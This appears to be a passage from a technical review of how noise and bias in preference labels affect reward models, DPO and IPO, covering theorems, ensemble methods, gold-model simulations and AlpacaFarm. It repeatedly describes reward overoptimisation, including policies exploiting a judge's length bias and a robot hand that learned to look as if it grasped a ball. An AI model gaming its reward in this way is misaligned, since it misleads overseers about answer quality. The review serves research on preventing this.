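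Across a whole dataset, the reward model converges to r + c × length instead of r, where c is the judge's bonus per unit of length. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes the estimate of this wrong function more precise. Developers who test the reward model on held-out labels from that judge won't notice the error, because the wrong function predicts those labels best. To detect it, they need labels from a source without the same bias.

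The reward model learns the bonus even from pairs that the judge labels correctly, and applies it to new answers.

Independent label flips do similar damage on any group of prompts where annotators are wrong more than half the time, because adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

### What noiseless labels leave undetermined

If an LM judge correctly picks A on the bread question every time, the reward model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the rewards for A and B. The loss on this pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it never reaches a minimum. The same holds for a whole dataset if the model can rank every labelled pair as the labels do, because doubling all its rewards then lowers the loss further.

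The labels therefore determine only the order. The scale depends on when developers stop training and on any penalty they put on large rewards. A better training method could not recover the scale from the labels, since the judge would produce the same labels whether A were 0.85 or 8.5 better than B.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the consequences for DPO. If annotators prefer A with probability p, the best DPO policy changes the log-odds of A against B, relative to the starting model, by

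log(p / (1 − p)) / β

For p = 0.7 the change is 0.85/β, and for p = 0.99 it is 4.6/β, so the KL penalty constrains the policy less as preferences become more deterministic. A larger β makes both changes smaller. At p = 1 the change is infinite for any β, so the policy never produces B, however likely B was under the starting model.

Azar and colleagues define p as an average over people, so for human preferences it rarely equals 1. For a judge that gives the same verdict every time, p is 0 or 1 on every pair. Noiseless model labels are therefore the extreme case of the problem Azar and colleagues describe, even when all the labels are correct.

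Human datasets have this problem too, because most pairs in them have very few labels. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the true preference is 0.8, but the few annotators all choose the same answer. Three annotators would all choose the better answer 51 per cent of the time. With one annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. With so few labels per pair, noise helps to set the scale of the rewards only if the model has to treat similar pairs alike, so that contradictory labels on them keep its rewards from growing too large. A model that memorises each pair separately loses this benefit and also learns the mistakes.

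According to Azar and colleagues, methods with a separate reward model suffer less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards from growing towards infinity. DPO has no such step, though early stopping can provide some of the same protection. Their argument is based on common practice and is not a theorem.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. The loss for each labelled pair is smallest when the log-odds change is exactly 1/(2β), so even unanimous labels have a finite target. IPO's optimum depends linearly on the preference probabilities, so uniform flips at rate ρ multiply every log-odds change by 1 − 2ρ. Large and small gaps therefore shrink by the same proportion, and a flip rate of 25 per cent is exactly equivalent to doubling β.

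*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO's finite target is the same for every pair, so it exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones. This is true when each answer appears in only one comparison. If each answer appears in many, the targets average out, and the fitted gap between two answers depends on the share of other answers each one beats. An answer that beats 90 per cent of the others ends up 0.3/β ahead of one that beats 60 per cent. Noiseless labels can therefore show where an answer ranks among many, but not how much better it is.

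IPO also does not keep the policy close to its starting point in every respect. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO lost considerable accuracy on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. One likely reason is that IPO's loss constrains only the relative probability of the two answers in each pair, so the probabilities of other outputs can drift.

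### Whether disagreement measures strength of preference

Unlike noiseless labels, noisy labels can show how much better one response is than another, because under the Bradley-Terry model the proportion of annotators who prefer each response indicates the difference in reward.

However, inferring a reward gap from a split among annotators requires an assumption about how their biases vary. Sun and colleagues note that a normal distribution is as natural a choice as the logistic one behind the Bradley-Terry formula. The two imply similar gaps when annotators are divided, but not when they are nearly unanimous. Under the logistic assumption, the gap implied by a 99.9 per cent preference is 8.2 times the gap implied by a 70 per cent preference, while under the normal assumption it is 5.9 times.

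A more serious objection is that annotators disagree for different reasons. Suppose about 70 per cent of labels favour A. Everyone may find A slightly better but judge inconsistently. A may be far better, with a true reward gap of 3, but careless annotators flipped a quarter of the labels. Or the question may be one of taste, and 30 per cent of people firmly prefer B. In all three cases, the reward model fits a gap of a little under 1. That gap is right in the first case, far too small in the second, and matches no one's preference in the third.

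The split also does not measure how strongly people hold their preferences. If 70 per cent mildly prefer response A for its tone and 30 per cent strongly object to it as offensive, the reward model gives A the higher score. Disagreement is therefore evidence that two responses are close in quality only where researchers have reason to think that everyone applies the same standard and makes more mistakes when the responses are closer.

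A theorem by Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, seems to favour clear preferences over noisy ones. It bounds the regret, meaning the true reward lost by always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward. If the reward model's squared error is E, the regret is at most a constant times

E^(1 / (3 − 2α))

where α measures how clearly annotators prefer the best answer to the others. At α = 0 there is no restriction on how close the preferences are, and α = 1 is the noiseless limit. For E = 0.001, the expression is 0.1 at α = 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

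This does not contradict the argument that noise is informative, because the theorem takes the error E as given. In the model of Luo and colleagues, preferences are clear because the best answer is much better than the rest, so a moderate error in the rewards rarely changes which answer wins. Making the labels on close pairs more consistent would not increase the difference in quality between the answers. The theorem does suggest that the scale matters less when the best answer is much better than the others and developers only want to select it.

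### How much reward a set of comparisons can buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons. It assumes a large pool of answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The policy then picks a relevant answer, but its average KL divergence from a starting policy that ignores the rewards can be at most K.

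One theorem covers noiseless, correct labels and another covers Bradley-Terry labels. The upper limit on the gain over the starting policy is the same in both:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The theorems also give a lower limit, which some set of comparisons and some starting policy can achieve once p√(2M) is at least 4:

gain ≥ c × s × √(min(K, log(p√(2M))))

The constant c is fixed for noiseless labels, but for Bradley-Terry labels it depends on the scale of the noise relative to s. Noise therefore changes c, but the gain still grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. If every answer is relevant and K is large, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit only from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations.

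The upper limit combines two arguments, the first of which concerns the KL budget. Raising the mean of a normally distributed reward with standard deviation s by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2s²), so a budget of K allows a gain of at most s√(2K).

The other concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can at best find the best of these. The expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most s√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the term in log M.

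Neither argument depends on how accurate the labels are. The limit would hold even if the policy had access to the true reward of every compared answer, so getting the same limit with noisy labels doesn't show that noise is harmless. Evidence about the effect of noise has to come from the lower limit.

To prove the lower limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. If the labels are noiseless, these comparisons give the complete ranking. If the labels are noisy, Aouad and colleagues rank each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Each answer is in many comparisons, so the noise averages out, and the reward lost by choosing the apparent winner instead of the real one tends to zero as M grows. The policy then draws a random subset of at most e^K relevant answers and picks the highest-ranked, which keeps it within the KL budget.

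The noise averages out very slowly in this proof. If its scale equals s, about a third of the labels are wrong, and the proof's bound on the lost reward falls below one standard deviation only after roughly 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The bound is crude, so the true loss is probably much smaller, but the theorem does not show how much reward is lost to noise at realistic dataset sizes. The same paper's simulations, with and without label noise, are more informative about that loss.

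Several assumptions limit what the theorems imply about language models. The theorems assume that rewards are independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about a similar one, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise. They also assume that rewards are normally distributed, but for each of four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores of a large reward model had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Finally, the policy in the proof optimises the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the labels, so a larger KL budget can never reduce the expected true reward. The theorems therefore predict a plateau rather than the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

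The lower limit also requires labels without bias. To calculate the effect of bias in the same model, suppose a judge labels pairs by its own score and always gives the same pair the same label. Its score is jointly normal with the true reward and has a correlation of κ with it. Picking the answer the judge scores highest then yields κ times the gain from picking the answer with the highest true reward. If the judge mislabels a tenth of all pairs, κ is 0.95, and if it mislabels a quarter, κ is 0.71. More comparisons reveal the judge's ranking more exactly but leave κ unchanged, so a policy trained on the second judge's labels loses 29 per cent of the possible gain however many pairs the judge labels.

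Even this bias is mild, because the true reward still rises, on average, with the judge's score. If the judge's error is exploitable, the true reward can fall as the score rises.

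## Experiments that add label noise to a known reward

To measure how much reward a policy loses to label noise, researchers need to know the true reward, so they treat the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. They label pairs of answers with the gold model, train a smaller reward model on those labels, optimise a policy against the smaller model, and score the policy with the gold model. To study noise, they reverse some of the labels before training and leave everything else the same.

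Gao and colleagues, whose design most later simulations copy, did not reverse any labels. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, usually on 90,000 labels, all of which favoured the answer with the higher gold score. The policies still overoptimised, so overoptimisation doesn't require label noise.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

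Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak's height and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

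Gao and colleagues also considered whether noise in the learned reward could explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Some of the selection then goes into picking answers with lucky noise. Each gain of 1 in the learned reward raises the gold reward by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

on average. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. But the gold reward never falls, so noise of this kind slows progress without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those in its training data, which correct labels do not prevent.

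### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added label noise to this design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their learned reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They made two versions of a dataset of answer pairs for 46,000 prompts, one with all the labels correct and one with 25 per cent of them wrong. They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the learned models, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers and PPO with 3,000 steps.

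Coste and colleagues chose 25 per cent label noise because human annotators often disagree about that much. But if annotators make independent mistakes, 25 per cent disagreement implies that each is wrong only about 15 per cent of the time. Annotators who were each wrong 25 per cent of the time would disagree on 37.5 per cent of pairs, which is within the range of human disagreement that Coste and colleagues cite, but near its upper end.

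The noise made overoptimisation easier to produce. When Coste and colleagues tried to reproduce the best-of-n results of Gao and colleagues, they had difficulty seeing overoptimisation with the number of answers they could generate. They used 25 per cent noise to make it visible, and they note that this fits an earlier noise experiment in AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework.

One likely reason is that flips reduce the information in the labels. By the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule from the previous section, 46,000 labels with a quarter reversed are about as informative as 11,500 correct ones for telling close answers apart. Gao and colleagues had already found more overoptimisation with fewer labels.

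Label noise that doesn't average out during training also becomes a systematic error in the reward model. A trained reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so if a few randomly flipped labels led it to overvalue some phrase, it overvalues that phrase in every answer. A policy can exploit this just as it would exploit an error learned from a biased judge.

### Ensembles of reward models

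Coste and colleagues tested whether using several reward models could protect a policy from the errors of any single model. They trained five models on the same labels with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average, and worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which penalises answers on which the models disagree.

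Suppose four of the models consider answer Y worse than answer X, but the fifth overrates Y badly:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The mean favours Y because of a single faulty score, while the other two methods favour X.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels had no added noise and by about 75 per cent when they did. With noisy labels, mean optimisation still led to overoptimisation, but the two conservative methods did not.

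The two percentages probably exaggerate how much more ensembles help when labels are noisy. They are relative to the score of a single reward model, which is presumably lower under noise, and a reward has no natural zero from which to calculate percentages. Win rates avoid both problems, and they are almost the same with and without noise. Answers chosen by the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat those chosen by single reward models 57.2 per cent of the time without noise and 58.2 per cent with it.

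Averaging also looks better on this measure. Under noise, its answers won 57.8 per cent of the time, close to the 58.3 per cent for worst-case optimisation. It failed more clearly in PPO with the smallest reward models, where it won 50.8 per cent of comparisons with single models, while worst-case optimisation won 57.9 per cent and uncertainty-weighted optimisation won 59.0 per cent.

In PPO, the conservative methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward substantially. The single-model result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a KL penalty acted only like early stopping.

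The variance between the five models in the ensemble started low with correct labels and much higher with 25 per cent of labels flipped. In the noisy case, it rose about 2.5 times as PPO maximised the mean, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that some of the models overrated. With the uncertainty penalty, it rose by only about 20 per cent.

This protection depends on the models making different mistakes. All five learned from the same labels, so if those labels consistently favoured longer answers, all five would learn to prefer them, and their agreement would hide the error. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, warn that all members of an ensemble may also make the same errors on answers unlike the training data. Ensembles therefore protect better against the effects of random flips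 than against a biased LM judge.

### Noise that depends on the reward gap

Coste and colleagues flipped labels without regard to how close the two answers' gold scores were. Aouad and colleagues instead used scores from a 70-billion-parameter gold model to draw each label from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the wrong labels fell on pairs with close scores. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off to get 300,000 comparisons. Of the sampled labels, 33.6 per cent disagreed with the gold scores.

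They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To test each one without training a policy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the reward model for best-of-n selection. They also reweighted the same answers by the exponential of the reward, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimisation. Their theory predicts that this peak grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so they fitted the curve a + b√(log M). The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak reward that the curve explains:

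| Reward model | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

No noisy run is reported for the 4B model. The curve fits a little less well with noise. For the noisy 0.6B models, a curve in log M fits very slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant. Both curves imply strongly diminishing returns, and a straight line in M fits far worse in every condition.

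These results fill part of a gap in the theory. With about a third of the labels wrong, as they were here, the proof's bound on the lost reward is useless at any realistic dataset size, but the experiment showed roughly the predicted growth with at most 300,000 labels. Each answer also appeared in only one comparison, whereas the proof is for data in which every pair of answers is compared. The noise could average out only because the reward models learned features that many answers share.

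But the fits do not show that noise has little effect on gold reward, because Aouad and colleagues estimated a and b separately for each condition. If noise halved the gain in gold reward at every dataset size, a and b would halve and R² would stay the same. The paper shows the gold rewards only in graphs, so its numerical results describe the shape of the growth, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

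Recording the peak also leaves out any damage from optimising too far. Finding the peak requires the gold reward, which developers of real systems don't have. Noise could make the gold reward fall more steeply after the peak without changing the peak itself, and the fitted curves would stay the same.

### Studies that seem to disagree about moderate noise

Some studies report that moderate noise has little effect on reward models. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

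Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for labels that also record the strength of a preference, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known preferences. The model trained with 25 per cent of labels replaced was as accurate as the one trained on the original labels, and the models still learned something useful with 50 per cent replaced.

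In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) call policy quality "highly sensitive" to noise. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users' questions, with labels from an 11-billion-parameter gold model. They measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's outputs to those of the starting model. Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower this win rate by as much as 30 points.

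Differences in noise rate explain most of the conflict. The large drops that Gao, Alon and Metzler reported occurred above 40 per cent noise. Below 30 per cent, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. At 45 per cent, the policy still beat the starting model more than half the time. It did worse than the starting model only at 50 per cent, where the labels held no information.

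The theory of random flips predicts this pattern. The table applies the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule to a dataset of 100,000 labels:

| Flip rate | Remaining lead over chance (1 − 2ρ) | Equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Raising the noise from 10 to 20 per cent removes less than half of the remaining information, while raising it from 40 to 45 per cent removes three quarters. Since accuracy and gold reward grow slowly with the number of labels, the losses at low noise have little effect. The last row is below the 2,000 or so labels that reward models needed to do much better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The rule is only approximate and applies to close pairs, but it explains why the same labels can seem robust at 20 per cent noise and fragile at 40.

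The noise rates in the two accuracy studies also need converting to a common measure. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. On a seven-point scale, a random label reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing 25 per cent of clear preferences reverses only about 11 per cent, and replacing 50 per cent reverses about 21 per cent. Both reversal rates are in the range where Gao, Alon and Metzler also found small effects.

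Shen and colleagues added random flips to labels that already contained errors. If 16 per cent of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30 per cent of all labels at random would bring the total error rate to about 36 per cent.

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of a reward model's best accuracy makes the damage from label noise look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70 per cent, guessing scores 71 per cent on this measure. A model that keeps 95 per cent of its best accuracy would be right on about 67 per cent of pairs and retain most of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 79 per cent, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did on HH-RLHF, would be right on only 55 per cent of pairs and lose about three quarters of that advantage.

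### Lost confidence

Shen and colleagues attribute the robustness to the reward models becoming less confident. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but mostly stayed on the same side of it. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which answer scores higher. This agrees with the theory, in which flipping 30 per cent of perfect labels confines every probability to between 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the order of the answers.

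Label noise can improve a reward model's calibration by making it less confident. Shen and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the difference between that probability and how often the predictions come true. For UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 per cent flipped, because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and the flips corrected this. But the model did not learn more about which answers are better. Good calibration does not require that knowledge, since a model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

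Coste and colleagues found that label noise made best-of-n overoptimise. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the flipped labels must have changed which answers scored highest, not just lowered the reward model's confidence. In PPO, lower confidence alone should reduce overoptimisation, because shrinking the rewards has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty.

Lost confidence is a better explanation for the DPO results. If the only errors are uniform flips at rate ρ, DPO with enough labels changes the log-odds between a better and a worse answer by log((1 − ρ)/ρ)/β. At the β of 0.5 that Gao, Alon and Metzler used, the change is 4.4 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 1.7 at 30 per cent and 0.4 at 45 per cent. Noisier labels therefore keep the policy closer to the starting model, and its win rate should be closer to one half. This would also explain why a stronger KL penalty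 generally didn't help in their experiments and sometimes made the results worse, since a larger β keeps the policy even closer to the starting model.

### Accuracy on ordinary pairs and accuracy under optimisation

A reward model can be accurate on test pairs and still be a poor target for optimisation, because optimisation favours the answers that the model scores highest. Suppose a reward model hugely overrates one answer in every 1,000. Only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain such an answer, so these errors lower test accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled answers will be an overrated one about 63 per cent of the time, and with 12,500 samples it almost always will be.

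The reward model's accuracy also falls on the answers that a policy learns to write. Dai and colleagues collected answers produced during reinforcement learning and compared each with an answer from the starting model. They called an answer supported if it contained only tokens that the reward model's training data made possible at that point in the text. The learned reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons involving supported answers, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1 per cent for unsupported answers. Unsupported answers became more common as reinforcement learning went on. An accuracy test like that of Shen and colleagues measures something closer to the accuracy on supported answers.

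It is less clear whether test results predict overoptimisation at all. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss (the loss on held-out labels) were equally robust to optimisation. Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not predict which of their reward models would be overoptimised, and the model with the highest loss was not. These findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared models that differed greatly in size and data, whereas the models of Coste and colleagues differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same loss. Validation loss may separate good reward models from bad ones without distinguishing between similar ones.

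The training method may also contribute to the different results. Shen and colleagues and Afsharrad and colleagues trained only reward models, while Gao, Alon and Metzler trained policies with DPO. Gao and colleagues expect their findings to extend to PPO because it optimises the same objective as DPO, but did not test this. Separating the effect of the training method from that of the measure would require training a reward model, a PPO policy and a DPO policy on the same noisy labels.

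### Errors that the simulations leave out

The simulations treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they cannot detect its mistakes. If the gold model overrates confident nonsense, a policy that learns to write it counts as improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, which their design doesn't capture. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a learned model may imitate a gold model more easily than it would imitate people. Aouad and colleagues reduce this problem somewhat by using a gold model from the Llama family and learned models from the Qwen family.

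These experiments also simplify the noise. Coste et al. and Shen et al. used only uniform flips. Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, Bradley-Terry noise, and normally distributed errors added to each answer's gold score. They found that all three did similar damage at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type.

The type of noise affected whether filtering the data helped. Gao, Alon and Metzler removed pairs on which the gold model was less than 80 per cent confident, which discarded more than half the data. This improved the policies when errors were concentrated on close pairs, but not when labels were flipped uniformly, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. Their filter used the gold reward, so a filter based on a learned reward would probably do less well.

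The errors added to gold scores were meant to represent the mistakes of reward models that act as labellers. But they were drawn at random, regardless of what the answers said, whereas the errors of a real reward model or LM judge depend on the text. The finding that the type of noise matters little therefore covers only three kinds of random error, not systematic errors.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested an error that they call systematic by moving labels one step on the seven-point scale. Even when they moved every label, accuracy on RewardBench was between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. A one-step change can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. The experiment therefore tests whether the reward model tolerates annotators who use the scale differently, not whether it tolerates a bias that reverses labels, as a judge's bias can.

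The noiseless condition in these experiments also simulates an LM judge poorly, because its labels are correct by definition. A closer simulation would add a length bonus to the gold scores before labelling the pairs, then evaluate the policy on the gold scores without the bonus.

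## AlpacaFarm: the same methods trained on human, noisy simulated and near-noiseless labels

In simulations with a gold model, people supply none of the labels, so the results can't show whether human labels have the same effects. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the same methods on labels from crowdworkers and from language models, and had people judge some of the resulting policies. It is still the most direct test of whether findings from one preference source hold for another, although its models are now old. The policies started from LLaMA 7B, and the LM judges were GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older text-davinci-003.

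Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap simulator in which researchers could develop training methods before paying for human labels. Simulated labels serve that purpose if researchers reach the same conclusions with them as with human labels, even if the policies trained on the simulated labels are poor.

### Three sources of labels

The experiment began with a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. This model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and three preference sources labelled the pairs.

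The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Dubois and colleagues chose them from a pool of 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70 per cent of the questions in a qualifying test.

The second source was a pool of 13 simulated annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for text-davinci-003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of them included an instruction to prefer long or short answers. To imitate people's inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues also replaced half the pool's labels with coin tosses. This flipped 25 per cent of all the labels and halved the cost, because no model had to judge the pairs labelled by coin toss.

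The third source was a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0.

Before any labels were flipped, all three kinds of label agreed with people about equally often. The pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65 per cent of pairs, a further crowdworker matched that vote on 66 per cent, and one of the GPT-4 prompts matched it on 68 per cent. Flipping a quarter of the pool's labels should lower its agreement to about 58 per cent.

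The sources differed much more in consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured a source's variance as the share of its labels that differ from the majority of three other labels from the same source. It was 0.35 for the crowdworkers, 0.43 for the pool with flips, 0.26 for the pool without them, and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4's variance was above zero even at temperature 0, probably in part because the order of the answers was random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also describes LM judgements as showing less disagreement than people's judgements do.

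### Overoptimisation with two of the three sources

Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on each source's labels and optimised policies against these models with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n answers. They measured each policy's win rate, which is how often an evaluator preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-003. The evaluators were crowdworkers for policies trained on human labels, the unflipped pool for those trained on the noisy simulated labels, and the GPT-4 prompt for those trained on its labels.

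With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best with about 16 answers. With the near-noiseless GPT-4 labels, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 had a much higher win rate than PPO. With human labels, PPO had the higher win rate, at 55 per cent against 51 per cent for best-of-n. Researchers relying on the GPT-4 labels would have picked the wrong method and optimised for too long.

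Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so cause much of the overoptimisation. In an ablation with best-of-n, they separated the effect of flipping labels from that of using a pool of 13 annotators. Without flips, win rates kept rising with more samples for both the GPT-4 prompt and the full pool. Flipping 25 per cent of the GPT-4 prompt's labels seemed to be enough to produce overoptimisation, and the effect was strongest when they flipped the pool's labels. Of the flip rates they compared (0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent), 25 per cent was the lowest that produced overoptimisation.

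AlpacaFarm set the simulator's label-flip rate at 25 per cent for this reason, so overoptimisation in the simulator is not independent evidence that the simulated annotators behave like people. It does show that enough random flips can cause overoptimisation in a policy that would otherwise not overoptimise.

### Whether human inconsistency is large enough

The variance figures allow a rough check on this explanation. Suppose that a source departs from its usual verdict equally often on every pair. The unflipped pool's variance of 0.26 then implies that it does so about 20 per cent of the time. Adding 25 per cent flips should raise the variance to 0.43, which is what Dubois and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives approximate values for the two conditions without a reported variance, assuming that the comparison of flip rates used the pool's labels:

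| Labels | Variance | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | about 0.38 | Apparently |
| Pool, 17.5% flips | about 0.39 | No |
| Pool, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

The pool would need a flip rate of only about 12 per cent to match the crowdworkers' variance. Since 17.5 per cent was not enough to produce overoptimisation, 12 per cent probably would not have been either. The crowdworkers' labels may contain errors that do more damage than uniform flips, or a reward model built from a language model may learn another language model's preferences more easily than people's.

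The evidence for this gap is not strong. Two conditions with almost the same variance (0.38 and 0.39) seem to have had different outcomes. The main win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 percentage points, so noise could easily hide a shallow decline or look like one.

The flips were also equally likely on easy and hard pairs. The crowdworkers called one answer only "slightly better" on about 18 per cent of pairs, and they presumably made mistakes more often on those. A later simulator, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), is closer to this pattern. It draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model trained on human feedback, so its errors fall more often on close pairs. But it isn't clear that human labels would do more harm than random flips because their errors are concentrated on close pairs. In the DPO experiments of Gao, Alon and Metzler, uniform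 and margin-dependent noise did similar harm at the same noise rate.

### What same-source evaluation hides

In each of the three conditions, the evaluator came from the same source as the training labels, so the win rate could fall only if the policy moved away from what that source preferred. As with a gold model, this evaluation cannot detect the source's own mistakes. The win rate did not fall with GPT-4 labels, which shows that the reward model imitated GPT-4 well over the range tested, but not that people would have found the answers better and better.

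To settle this, people would have to judge policies trained on GPT-4 labels at several stages of optimisation. Dubois and colleagues had people judge only one such policy, trained with PPO for 30 steps.

The condition trained on human labels has the same weakness. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62 per cent of the time, close to the pool's 64 per cent, and they preferred answers containing lists 69 per cent of the time. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, the average answer grew from 278 characters to 683. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model gave one sentence about the German people. The policy trained on human labels produced a paragraph that described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor, and the output of the one trained on simulated labels said that the Romans had renamed the city "Berlinium".

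Crowdworkers even gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1 per cent compared with 52.9 per cent. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, because they had asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a slightly different evaluation by LM judges, ChatGPT without that limit won 89 per cent of the time and the PPO policy 44 per cent. If the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers is a bias, a policy can raise its win rate with them by exploiting that bias, without giving better answers.

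The crowdworkers' win rate fell anyway, so same-source evaluation can still reveal some overoptimisation. It detects the errors that a reward model makes when it learns from noisy or scarce labels, but it misses the biases that the labels and the evaluator share.

### Why noiseless gold labels also led to overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noiseless gold labels, which seems to conflict with the GPT-4 result. The two are compatible if noise makes the decline start earlier instead of causing it. The best of 1,024 answers is only about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, so if the win rate peaks beyond that distance, it will still be rising at best-of-1,024. Coste and colleagues also had difficulty observing the decline before they added noise.

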